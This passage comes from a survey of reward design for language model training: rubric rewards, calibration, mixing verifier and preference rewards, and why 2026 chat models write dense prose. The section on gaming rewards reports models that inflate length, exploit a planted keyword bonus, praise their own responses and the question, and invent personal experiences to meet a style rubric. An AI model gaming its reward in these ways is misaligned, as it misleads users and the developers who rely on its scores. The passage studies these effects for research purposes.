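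Liu and Wang found that a Brier term gave GRPO only a weak signal. Two sampled biographies make different claims, so the difference between their rewards depends mostly on those claims and little on how well calibrated each biography's confidence figures are. They therefore used DPO on pairs of answers with identical claims, where the preferred answer had corrected confidence figures. In a later GRPO stage, they rewarded true claims and left out the tokens that expressed confidence, much as DCPO separates the two.

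On FactBench, a test of long factual answers, the AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667, and the ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136. After this change, a true claim had a higher confidence than a false one about two-thirds of the time, which helps filter out doubtful claims but is far from reliable. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration worsened, with the ECE rising from 0.124 to 0.189.

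## Rewarding work that has no checkable answer (2025 and 2026)

The rewards for abstaining and for calibrated confidence all depend on knowing whether an answer is right. A condolence letter or a plan for a school trip has no right answer, so developers who want to improve such work with reinforcement learning need another source of scores. The older source is the reward model used in RLHF, and a newer one is the rubric. A rubric lists what a good response to a particular request should contain, and a judge model checks the response against the list. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces rubrics to late 2024 and 2025, when developers were looking for ways to extend RLVR.

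A model can also write some of the criteria it is graded on. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes a rubric before it answers, and part of its reward depends on whether the answer meets that rubric. The model could earn this part by writing a few trivial criteria, so the method adds a second reward for meeting an external rubric.

### A rubric for a medical question

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and as many science questions. A language model turned a reference answer to each question into a list of criteria, seven or eight on average. In the simplest version of their reward, the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and each criterion has a weight w:

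reward = Σ w·c / Σ w

If the only criterion is that the answer matches the known one, this reward is the same as the ordinary RLVR reward. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a named pitfall 0.9.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because rapid correction can harm the patient. In the table, the question's rubric is applied to two invented answers. The first shows the full calculation and recommends giving all 780 mEq, while the second recommends 150 mEq and explains why, without any calculation.

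| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with calculation | Partial dose, no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Says that the deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | yes | no |
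| Avoids the pitfall of leaving out the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

The answer with the risky dose scores slightly higher because four of the seven criteria concern the calculation. Training with GRPO would therefore favor that answer, although a doctor would be unlikely to prefer it.

The wording of a rubric's criteria also affects the score. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting the criterion is good. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) found that most pitfalls in the released data instead begin with phrases like "Does not mention". The pitfall in this rubric is also worded that way. A judge that took it literally and added 0.9 for meeting it would reward the omission, and the two scores would become 0.68 and 0.32.

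Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and several rewards, and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a score from 1 to 10 and sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
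| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

In the rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, which worked better than adding up the weights. Much of the benefit came from the reference answer. Showing it to the judge added 7.8 points without any rubric, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. The paper says that even its weakest rubric method significantly beat the judge with a reference, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so the test resembles the reward, which makes a modest gain on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, useful support. In a further test, removing the pitfalls made no difference (37.2% either way). The researchers suggest this may be because a language model is bad at predicting what will go wrong, but the wording could also be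 the reason.

Rubrics can also supplement a verifier where one exists. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a small model trained only on final answers, which often reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. In a "miracle step", the model gets stuck and then writes down the correct result. When the researchers made it answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other flawed solutions. The model had probably memorized many of these answers. Grading whole solutions against a rubric for each problem reduced miracle steps by 71%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the rubric-trained model found a sound solution to 62.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% for the model trained only on final answers.

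### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Comparisons of RLVR with RLHF usually change the prompts and the reward together, so they can't show which of the two matters. Yin and colleagues separated them by training Qwen3-4B-Base repeatedly with the same PPO settings, no KL penalty and 5,000 prompts per run, varying only the source of the prompts and the source of the reward.

The math prompts were competition problems. The web prompts were questions from many fields, mostly scientific and technical. They had reference answers, and a small model checked the final answers. The chat prompts were open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of them concerned mathematics or statistics. The reward model never received a reference answer.

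| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

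Math scores depended little on either choice. The chat run, which had no correct answers to learn from, scored within a point of math RLVR on MATH-500 but 2.6 points lower on the harder AIME problems. Its reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so its gain didn't come from formatting. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model's scores may partly reflect correctness.

The base model also had much of the ability already. With 32 attempts at each AIME problem, it solved 33.3% of them at least once, compared with 36.7% for the chat-trained model and 38.9% for the math-trained one. These scores are much closer than the single-attempt scores, so training mostly made the model more reliable. Training on a thousand chat prompts was enough to raise the MATH-500 score to 76.4.

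The quality of open-ended responses depended on both the reward and the prompts. On math prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, presumably because solutions to competition problems differ in few ways that matter to a reader. The same change added 12.7 points on web prompts. With the reward model, switching from math to chat prompts added 26.9 points. More verifiable data didn't help. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3.

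The gap between math RLVR and chat training is the shortfall described earlier, but a base model has little conversational skill to lose. Yin and colleagues also repeated some runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already trained for chat. Math RLVR raised its chat scores slightly, from 20.8 to 23.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 26.0 to 27.2 on Arena-Hard. Chat training raised them much more, to 35.1 and 45.9, so this model showed the same shortfall but no loss in chat scores.

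A preference for long answers doesn't fully explain the gap. The chat-trained model wrote more, with a median of 729 tokens per AlpacaEval response compared with about 440 for the verifier runs. But adjusting Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting reduced its lead over math RLVR only from 15.2 points to 14.2. The pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter model (63.6 against 35.6 on AlpacaEval 2) and with smaller reward models.

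Other limits are harder to correct for. The models are small, and during training they gave single replies of at most 3,072 tokens, without a separate thinking mode. AI judges produced all the chat scores, and Yin and colleagues ran most configurations only once. The AlpacaEval 2 score can also change abruptly. In the chat run, it rose from 45.1 to 61.2 in the last third of training.

### Training on both, in sequence or together

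Yin and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training. Each stage of the sequential runs below was as long as a full run in the previous table, so these models had twice as much training.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Chat, then math with a verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, then web with a verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |
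| Math with a verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web with a verifier, then chat | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Half math, half chat, each with its own reward | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half math, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

The second row shows the nine-point loss on AlpacaEval 2 described earlier. With broader questions and a verifier, the score fell by only 0.8 points, so the narrow prompts seem to explain more of the loss than the verifier does. The loss is also somewhat uncertain, because the Arena-Hard score didn't fall and AlpacaEval 2 had been unstable.

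Forgetting can't explain all the results in the table, because the model that trained on math first and chat last scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 (48.8) than the one that trained on math last. Earlier math training seems to have made the chat stage less effective on AlpacaEval 2, but not on Arena-Hard, where all four sequential runs scored within three points of each other.

Training on a mix of chat and math, with a separate reward for each, scored 46.5 on AlpacaEval 2, against 61.2 for training on chat alone. But only half of the mixed run's responses were to chat prompts. Yin and colleagues also trained on chat alone with 3,000 prompts and half as many updates, which gave the same number of chat responses as the mixed run, about 31,000. That shorter run scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 78.6 on MATH-500. With equal amounts of chat training, adding math problems with a verifier therefore didn't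 lower the chat score, and it raised the math score by 2.4 points. This is good evidence, though from only one small model, that the two rewards can work together.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, report more conflict between types of task. When they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B with rubrics for creativity and empathy, it lost 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, a test of writing under constraints. Training it instead with rubrics for following instructions lowered its score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. They call this a "seesaw effect" and say that joint training on different task types often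 reduced overall performance. However, their published figures come from training on each type separately, so they show what happens to a skill that training leaves out and don't measure the effect of training on both at once.

Their remedy was to train in stages, first on strict instructions and then on creative and social tasks. The average over seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5, and the loss on IFEval shrank to 1.9 points. The paper describes the model's general abilities as preserved, which is fair for most of them. The AIME 2024 score rose from 77.5 to 81.7, but the score on a programming benchmark fell from 63.8 to 59.4 and GPQA Diamond from 63.0 to 60.4.

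Larger pipelines also combine the two kinds of reward. DeepSeek used preference rewards only near the end of R1's training. Huang and colleagues cite GLM-4.5, an open model from 2025, for techniques similar to their stages, and Yin and colleagues list Qwen3 and R1 as production pipelines that use both kinds of reward. The combination is therefore practical, but it isn't possible to tell from a finished model what a different order would have produced.

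### Reasoning before a chat reply

RLVR taught models to write a long chain of thought, which might also help with emails and essay outlines. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) first compared open reasoning models trained on math with models they had trained on about 7,500 real user requests. On four tests of chat and creative writing, the math models averaged between 8.2 and 37.4, and the models trained on user requests averaged between 42.4 and 54.1. The comparison is loose because the models had very different training histories and some had learned only by imitation.

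Their main experiment is better controlled. One copy of a model learned to reason before replying and its twin learned to reply at once. Both first imitated examples from a Gemini model, and both then trained with GRPO on the score that a reward model gave the reply. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| | Chat, average of three tests | IFEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 10.1 | 75.6 | 45.2 |
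| SFT without reasoning | 18.5 | 70.8 | 28.8 |
| then GRPO without reasoning | 35.8 | 61.2 | 50.6 |
| SFT with reasoning | 19.4 | 72.3 | 40.6 |
| then GRPO with reasoning | 44.0 | 57.1 | 45.2 |

Reasoning raised chat scores by 8.2 points, so a long chain of thought doesn't in itself make a model worse at conversation. In a blind ranking of responses to 50 requests, people also preferred a reasoning model to its non-reasoning counterpart 62% of the time, a margin of only 12 responses.

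Scores in the IFEval column fall by up to 15 points within a run, and no verifier caused the loss. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute it to the reward model, which can't reliably detect whether a response followed an instruction such as to use no commas. Training on preferences thus didn't reliably reward a checkable skill, much as training on math doesn't reward conversation. The loss resembles the alignment tax of 2022 and suggests that a skill suffers because the reward omits it, regardless of the kind of reward.

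The choice of reward model made a large difference. On WildBench, a chat test scored from −100 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B reached 38.1 with the standard reward model, −5.9 with a weaker one and 40.9 with a newer, stronger one. But training with the strongest reward model lowered the score on a test of general knowledge from 61.1 to 47.7, a larger drop than with either of the others. The paper nevertheless concludes that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat.

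Bhaskar and colleagues also trained on equal numbers of chat and math prompts, and both skills improved. When they gave chat training to OpenThinker2-7B, the best of the math models, its average rose only from 37.4 to 40.5. Their own Qwen model of the same size, trained from a base model, reached 42.4. Yin and colleagues found a similar disadvantage on AlpacaEval 2 when math training came first.

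### Putting correctness first

In all these mixtures, each response gets either a verifier's score or a preference score. A math solution could get both, one for the answer and one for the quality of the work, and the developer would then have to decide how to combine them.

The usual way to combine several reward scores is to add them up. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, gives a weight of 0.5 to the rubric score, 0.2 each to format and citations, and 0.1 to the use of search. A report gets a total of 0.7 whether it scores 1 on the rubric and 0.4 on everything else, or 0.4 on the rubric and 1 on everything else, so neat formatting and citations can make up for poor content.

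*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) uses the rubric only to filter groups of answers. Training skips a group if every answer in it fails the basic requirements. This worked better than merging the rubric into a single reward.

Pronesti and colleagues replace the sum with a ranking. Their method, G3PO, puts every correct answer in a group above every wrong one, and within each set it ranks answers by the score of a process reward model, which judges the steps of the reasoning. The advantage depends only on an answer's rank in a group of G answers:

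advantage = 2 − 4 · (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

Suppose again that two of eight answers are correct, one with clear steps and one with garbled steps. With a verifier alone, both get an advantage of +1.73. Under G3PO, the clear one gets +2 and the garbled one +1.43, if the process reward model scores the clear one higher. Groups in which every answer is correct have no effect in ordinary GRPO, but under G3PO the answer with the highest process score gets +2 and the one with the lowest gets −2, so a model can also learn to reason more clearly from easy problems.

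The formula can reward wrong answers, a drawback the paper only partly mentions. In the same group, the two most plausible wrong answers rank third and fourth and get advantages of +0.86 and +0.29, so the update makes them more likely. If all eight answers are wrong, the process reward model alone determines the update, and the most plausible answer gets an advantage of +2.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged higher on seven math benchmarks with G3PO (42.1%) than with the best weighted sum (39.5%) or a verifier alone (37.4%). Pronesti and colleagues attribute the gain to the strict priority of correctness. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best weighted sum gave correctness a weight of 0.8, and they calculate that any weight above 0.5 puts every correct answer first. Using ranks instead of raw scores may also matter, since it limits how far a lone correct answer can dominate an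 update. The math results come from a single run.

They also tested medical models on 2,242 open-ended questions from Gunjal and colleagues' collection, with Claude Opus 5 as the judge. G3PO scored 48.1%, compared with 45.4% for the verifier alone and 19.1% for the process reward model alone. Training had never rewarded open-ended answers like these, so a preference for better reasoning seems to have carried over to them. None of the tests measured whether people found the solutions easier to read.

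### How models game these rewards

Reward models and judges only estimate quality, and a model can raise their scores without doing better work. Pronesti and colleagues measured this by training on math problems for three times the usual period:

| | Accuracy | Process reward model's score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards, usual length | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| Summed rewards, three times as long | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
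| G3PO, usual length | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO, three times as long | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

With summed rewards, the score for good reasoning rose by 40%, but the answers got slightly worse and more than doubled in length. G3PO reduced the loss of accuracy, but its responses also nearly doubled in length.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested how quickly models would exploit a flawed reward by raising it half a standard deviation whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The reasoning model exploited this sooner. After 70 training steps, 96% of its responses contained the word, compared with 19% for the model that answered without reasoning first. By step 100, both had reached about 95%.

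They also looked for habits that nobody had planted. The table shows how responses to chat requests changed during reward-model training:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Words per response | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Share ending with an offer to continue | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Share praising the response itself | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

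Longer answers may be more useful, and some readers like bullet points, but claiming that a response is comprehensive does not improve it. The reasoning model made such claims more often. It also scored higher on the chat benchmarks, but those also rely on AI judges, which may favor the same features.

Models can abuse rubrics in the same way. Early in training, Huang and colleagues noticed that some rewards were suspiciously high, and found responses that opened by praising the question or commented on their own quality. They wrote a detector for these habits and gave every flagged response a reward of zero. This prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had made longer training useless. However, the detector looks for a few typical phrasings, and a model may find others.

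Several papers from 2026 try to make the criteria harder to game. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives credit only for content that a response provides and can support. It also pairs each prompt with a copy that changes one important fact, so that a stock answer can't fit both. *RARE* (2026) revises the rubric during training as the model improves, because a criterion stops affecting GRPO's update once all eight responses in a group meet it. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is mainly at the top of the scale, where a reward can't distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones.

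Style is even harder to judge. One of Huang and colleagues' rubrics asks for plain narrative, with short sentences, restrained emotion and concrete detail, and penalizes anything that sounds like AI. To show the effect of training on it, they asked a model when in its life it had felt most alive. Before training, the model said it had no such experiences and offered to help the user reflect on theirs. Afterwards, it described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, where "My body was a symphony of ache" and the mountain became "a companion in the act of becoming". Huang and colleagues present this as more human and less formulaic, but the prose is far from plain, and the trek is a hallucination unless the user takes it as fiction.

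## Prose that became harder to read (2026)

In January 2026 someone at a town hall for developers asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that a company with limited capacity sometimes focuses on one thing and neglects another.

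Altman blamed OpenAI's priorities for the decline. He didn't say that training a model to reason must make it write badly, and he hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5. He also said that even models meant for coding should write well. The decline he admitted was between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2, which differ in more than their amount of RLVR. OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.5, a chat model without reasoning training, for natural conversation and help with writing, and GPT-5.2 mainly for spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects.

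### Complaints about Claude's style

From May 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude made similar complaints and nicknamed its style "Claudish". This anecdotal evidence comes from blogs, newsletters and forum posts by people annoyed enough to write them, so it can't show how many readers had trouble.

In May 2026, *Opus 4.7 is Terse*, a post in the newsletter The Closing Window, reported that Claude had become harder to follow on complex work. Anthropic had intended part of this change, and its release notes had announced a more direct tone and response lengths that vary with the task's complexity. The post's remedy was standing instructions that told Claude to define its terms and spell out its reasoning.

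In a June 2026 post on slhck.info, a blogger complained of stock phrases such as "Honest caveat" and of compressed half-sentences full of technical slang, such as Claude's proposal of a change "so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". The blogger also found that Claude lost track of what its readers knew. When asked for a corrected version of a report, it wrote for someone who had read the first version in detail, and labeled findings "Retracted" that a new reader had never seen. The blogger guessed that reinforcement learning on code edits caused this, because a list of changes describes an edit to a program well.

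Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, built a program that translates Claudish into plainer English. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, he explains that expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on" already existed in technical fields. Claude combines terms from many of these fields in short statements about complicated relationships, so a reader who knows only one field gets lost. Deng has noticed himself using some of the expressions.

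*‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (August 2026), from The AI Downside, a site that collects criticism of AI, quoted Reddit users who found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had become wordier and less reliable. Some had gone back to older versions. A reply can be both too long and too dense if it consists of many compressed sentences.

These models were very capable. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, just ahead of the next-best model.

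### Counting difficult constructions

In October 2026, Clark, Martin and Mahowald tested the impression that AI prose had become harder to understand in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading. The table gives an example of each from the models' output.

| Feature | What it is | Example |
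|---|---|---|
| Unattested word pair | two adjacent words that never occur together in a reference collection | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" |
| High trigram perplexity | words that are hard to predict from the two before them | "not really a gear trap" |
| Long dependency | a long distance between grammatically linked words | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" |
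| Object relative clause without "that" | a clause that leaves out the optional linking word | "the job you hate" |
| Stacked nouns | three or more nouns in one compound | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Denominal verb | a noun turned into a verb | "calendar it" |
| Inanimate subject | a thing that does what normally only a person or animal does | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |

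In the sentence about the cat, seven words separate the subject from its verb, so a reader has to remember the subject while reading them. Long sentences have longer gaps of this kind, so the researchers adjusted for sentence length. Several of the other constructions save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and "the problem bites" is shorter than "the problem causes an issue for somebody".

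The study covered 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5; three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol); and the open Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models: the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the base, instruct and reasoning versions of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B.

Twelve of the models each held ten casual conversations with another Claude model playing a user. The nine stronger ones also looked for bugs in five software projects and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner. All 14 wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments.

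Clark and colleagues compared the conversations with film and television subtitles, and the coding sessions with posts from the question site StackExchange. Their human writing samples also included Wikipedia and 2,934 highly rated essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. All nine stronger models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects than the human writers did. Most also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more object relative clauses without "that".

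For rare word pairs and inanimate subjects, the finding about all nine models rests only on a comparison with the school essays. The researchers used the subtitles and StackExchange posts to decide which word pairs were rare, so they couldn't also use those texts as a human baseline, and they didn't count inanimate subjects in either collection. A skilled adult would probably also use more unusual word combinations than a 14-year-old.

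### Translating the text and back

A second comparison doesn't need matching human text. Clark and colleagues used a machine translation model to translate every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. "Calendar it" might come back as "put it on the calendar". If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the model that wrote the text used it where another wording could have expressed the same content.

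In all three settings, almost all of the nine stronger models had more unattested word pairs and higher perplexity in their original text than in the translations. The same was largely true of denominal verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" were less common in the originals, which suggests that the models tend to leave out optional words. The results were weaker for essays. Only two models showed a significant change in stacked nouns, and dependencies stayed the same length or became slightly longer after translation.

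Machine translation favors common wording, so it would remove some rare word pairs from almost any text. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the changes themselves. The two Llama models and Olmo's base model changed little on the word measures, so translation doesn't have this effect on all machine-written English.

Within the Olmo family, the effects grew from the base model to the instruct model to the reasoning model. The reasoning model has only 7 billion parameters but showed effects about as large as those in the frontier models, so a model needn't be large to write this way. This comparison is the closest the study comes to a before-and-after test, and it suggests that the cause is post-training, perhaps reasoning training in particular. But the three versions learned from different example responses as well as different rewards. The base model wrote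 only essays, the setting with the smallest effects. In chat and essays, the reasoning model also ran with a different system prompt from the others, because its software discarded the researchers' prompt.

Nobody tested whether people found these texts hard to understand. Earlier research shows that such constructions slow readers on average, but many of the sentences counted here use easy ones, such as "the job you hate". Kirchner and colleagues had contractors check math solutions under a time limit, which shows that a direct test is practical.

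### What a length penalty does to grammar

Clark and colleagues propose that the difficult style comes from pressure to save words. People balance what is easy to say against what others can understand. A model rewarded for solving math and coding problems has no reader to consider, and the limit on how much text it can handle at once pushes it to use fewer tokens. The researchers couldn't observe a frontier model's training, so they tested the idea on a small model.

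They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. The reward was

R = c · f − λ · |y|

Here c is 1 if the sentence expresses every part of the event correctly and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if the response is a single well-formed sentence, |y| is its length in tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. The model could express most events in a shorter or longer way, such as "the book the professor wrote" or "the book that the professor wrote". The program accepted both, so the shorter one earned a higher reward only because of the length penalty.

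Suppose that all 16 sentences in a group are correct and half of them include "that". With λ = 0.03, the shorter sentences each get a reward 0.03 higher, so their advantage is +0.015 and that of the longer ones is −0.015. The researchers used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Ordinary GRPO would turn these advantages into +1 and −1, however small the penalty. A developer who adds a slight length penalty to ordinary GRPO could therefore strongly discourage optional words on easy problems, where every answer is right.

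A KL penalty with coefficient β limits the shift. If the shorter version saves Δ tokens, training would ideally end at

ln[P(short)/P(long)] = ln[P_ref(short)/P_ref(long)] + λΔ/β

where P_ref is the probability before training. The next table applies this formula to a model that starts out using both versions equally often and can save one token, with the study's β of 0.04.

| Length penalty per token (λ) | Share of shorter sentences at the optimum |
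|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 92% |

Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty keeps making the longer version less likely until that version disappears or training ends.

The runs behaved much as the formula predicts. Without a KL penalty, the model dropped an optional "that" more than 98% of the time at every length penalty, in the two trained constructions that allow it. With the KL penalty, this preference grew more gradually as the length penalty rose. People are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which helps readers, and a model that always drops it no longer provides this help.

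In the runs with neither penalty, the preference for the shorter version ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. This is the drift by chance that Lochab and colleagues described. The verifier left the style to chance, and the length penalty made the runs trained with it all move the same way.

The preference partly carried over to constructions the model hadn't practiced. It also dropped "that" from phrases such as "sure that the door was locked" and "so that we could follow along". But only one of four less closely related constructions changed, and only when there was no KL penalty. In that case, the model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house". It had mostly learned to omit "that", with a slight tendency to compress in general.

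The experiment falls far short of explaining Claudish. It used one small model and single sentences of at most 64 tokens, and all the shorter versions are normal English. It also doesn't show that companies penalize length in this way. Training against a verifier alone often makes text longer, as it did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If a length penalty is the cause, developers could probably reduce the damage by applying it only to the chain of thought.

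### Preference training and averaged taste

Nathan Lambert, who led the Tülu 3 project, explains poor AI prose differently in *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He attributes most of the recognizable style of chat models to post-training, especially training on people's preferences.

Style is one of many qualities that such training balances, and it is harder to measure than most. Companies aim at an average user, but people disagree about what good writing is, so averaging their preferences suppresses anything distinctive. Many users want information quickly, while good prose often takes longer to read. The people who write or rate training examples often earn a fixed amount per item, which discourages them from spending time on a richer answer. Developers also train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, but Lambert thinks the best writing has a clear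 opinion.

Lambert also reports that many people preparing the next Olmo release preferred models with lower scores on chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval. These benchmarks provide much of the evidence that chat training with a reward model repairs what math training neglects, so higher scores may partly reflect more of the style that Lambert dislikes.

Preference training explains bland or formulaic prose better than overly compressed prose. Clark and colleagues point out that human raters tend to reward long answers, and Bhaskar and colleagues' models became wordier when trained with a reward model. Pressure toward length shouldn't produce sentences with too few words. The sycophantic padding of earlier chat models and the clipped jargon of 2026 may need separate explanations, even if some models have both.

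The blogger cmart (2026), in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, doubts that preferences explain Claude's voice at all. The blogger argues that readers seem unlikely to prefer Claude's short, punchy sentences, since writers have competed for readers for centuries without arriving at them. This argument is weak, because a rater who compares two short answers may prefer a style that would be tiresome over a whole book. The blogger's stronger point is that GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 4 write more normally, so Anthropic must have had some choice in how Claude writes.

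The same post describes Kimi K3 as partly distilled from Claude and similar to it in style. If companies train on each other's output, a habit that several model families share may have started in only one of them. That would weaken the case for a common cause such as pressure to save tokens.

### Priorities and long sessions

Lambert agrees with Altman about priorities, writing that no company is ready to give up performance in math or coding for slightly better prose, and that there is little money in selling a model that writes well. He cites GPT-4.5, which wrote somewhat better than its contemporaries but was too slow and expensive to keep running. Its prose may have owed more to a large base model and light fine-tuning than to the absence of RLVR. If so, comparing it with GPT-5.2 is a poor way to judge the effects of reasoning training.

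Lambert calls the problem structural, but he attributes it to current training methods and the market they serve. He thinks a company could build a model for writing at a manageable cost by redoing all of its post-training, though he doesn't expect such a model to match the best human writers within a few years.

Session length may matter too. The slhck.info post reports that Claude's compressed style is common even in first replies, but gets worse the longer the model has been reasoning or using tools. Clark and colleagues found smaller effects in single essays than in long conversations and coding sessions, and suggest that repeated exchanges encourage compression. But essays are a different kind of writing, so the comparison doesn't isolate session length. Comparing early and late replies in the same conversations would be a better test.

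An agent in a long session mostly reads its own words, including its reasoning, and may simply continue in their style. Anthropic says that the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, is somewhat denser than that of earlier models and contains more jargon. If reports to users take on the style of the reasoning, a company could make them clearer by training the model to write a fresh explanation for someone who hasn't followed the work.

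### Writing for other models

The most specific account of why Claude's writing got worse comes from Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning it. He gave it on September 23, 2026, the day after Claude Opus 5.5 was released. *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he was answering the question of why Opus 4.6 had been the last Claude model to write really well.

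Kernion said that Anthropic had focused more on math and code in later models. It had also trained them extensively to write technical explanations for other AI models, which he considers the main cause of Claudish. Claude had learned to write for language models, which can keep far more in working memory than people can and notice finer details, so they have no trouble with text that people find overloaded.

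Kernion said that some rewards favor text that models understand and others favor text that people understand. By this account, prose became harder to read partly because training rewarded text that suited models, and also because verifiers ignored clarity. The more a company trains on math and code, the more it has to reward concise explanations that people can follow. He believes that Anthropic found a better balance with Opus 5.5, but he doesn't claim that it writes better than Opus 4.6.

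Kirchner and colleagues' experiment makes this explanation plausible. Their large model wrote readable solutions when a much smaller model judged them, but not when the judge was the same size. Rewarding a model for being understood by a second model can therefore help human readers if the second model is weak enough.

Kernion's account is still one employee's explanation, and it includes no figures or comparison between models trained with and without these rewards. OpenAI's public explanation for GPT-5.2 is less specific, because Altman described where the company had put its effort but not which part of the training had affected the prose.

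### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

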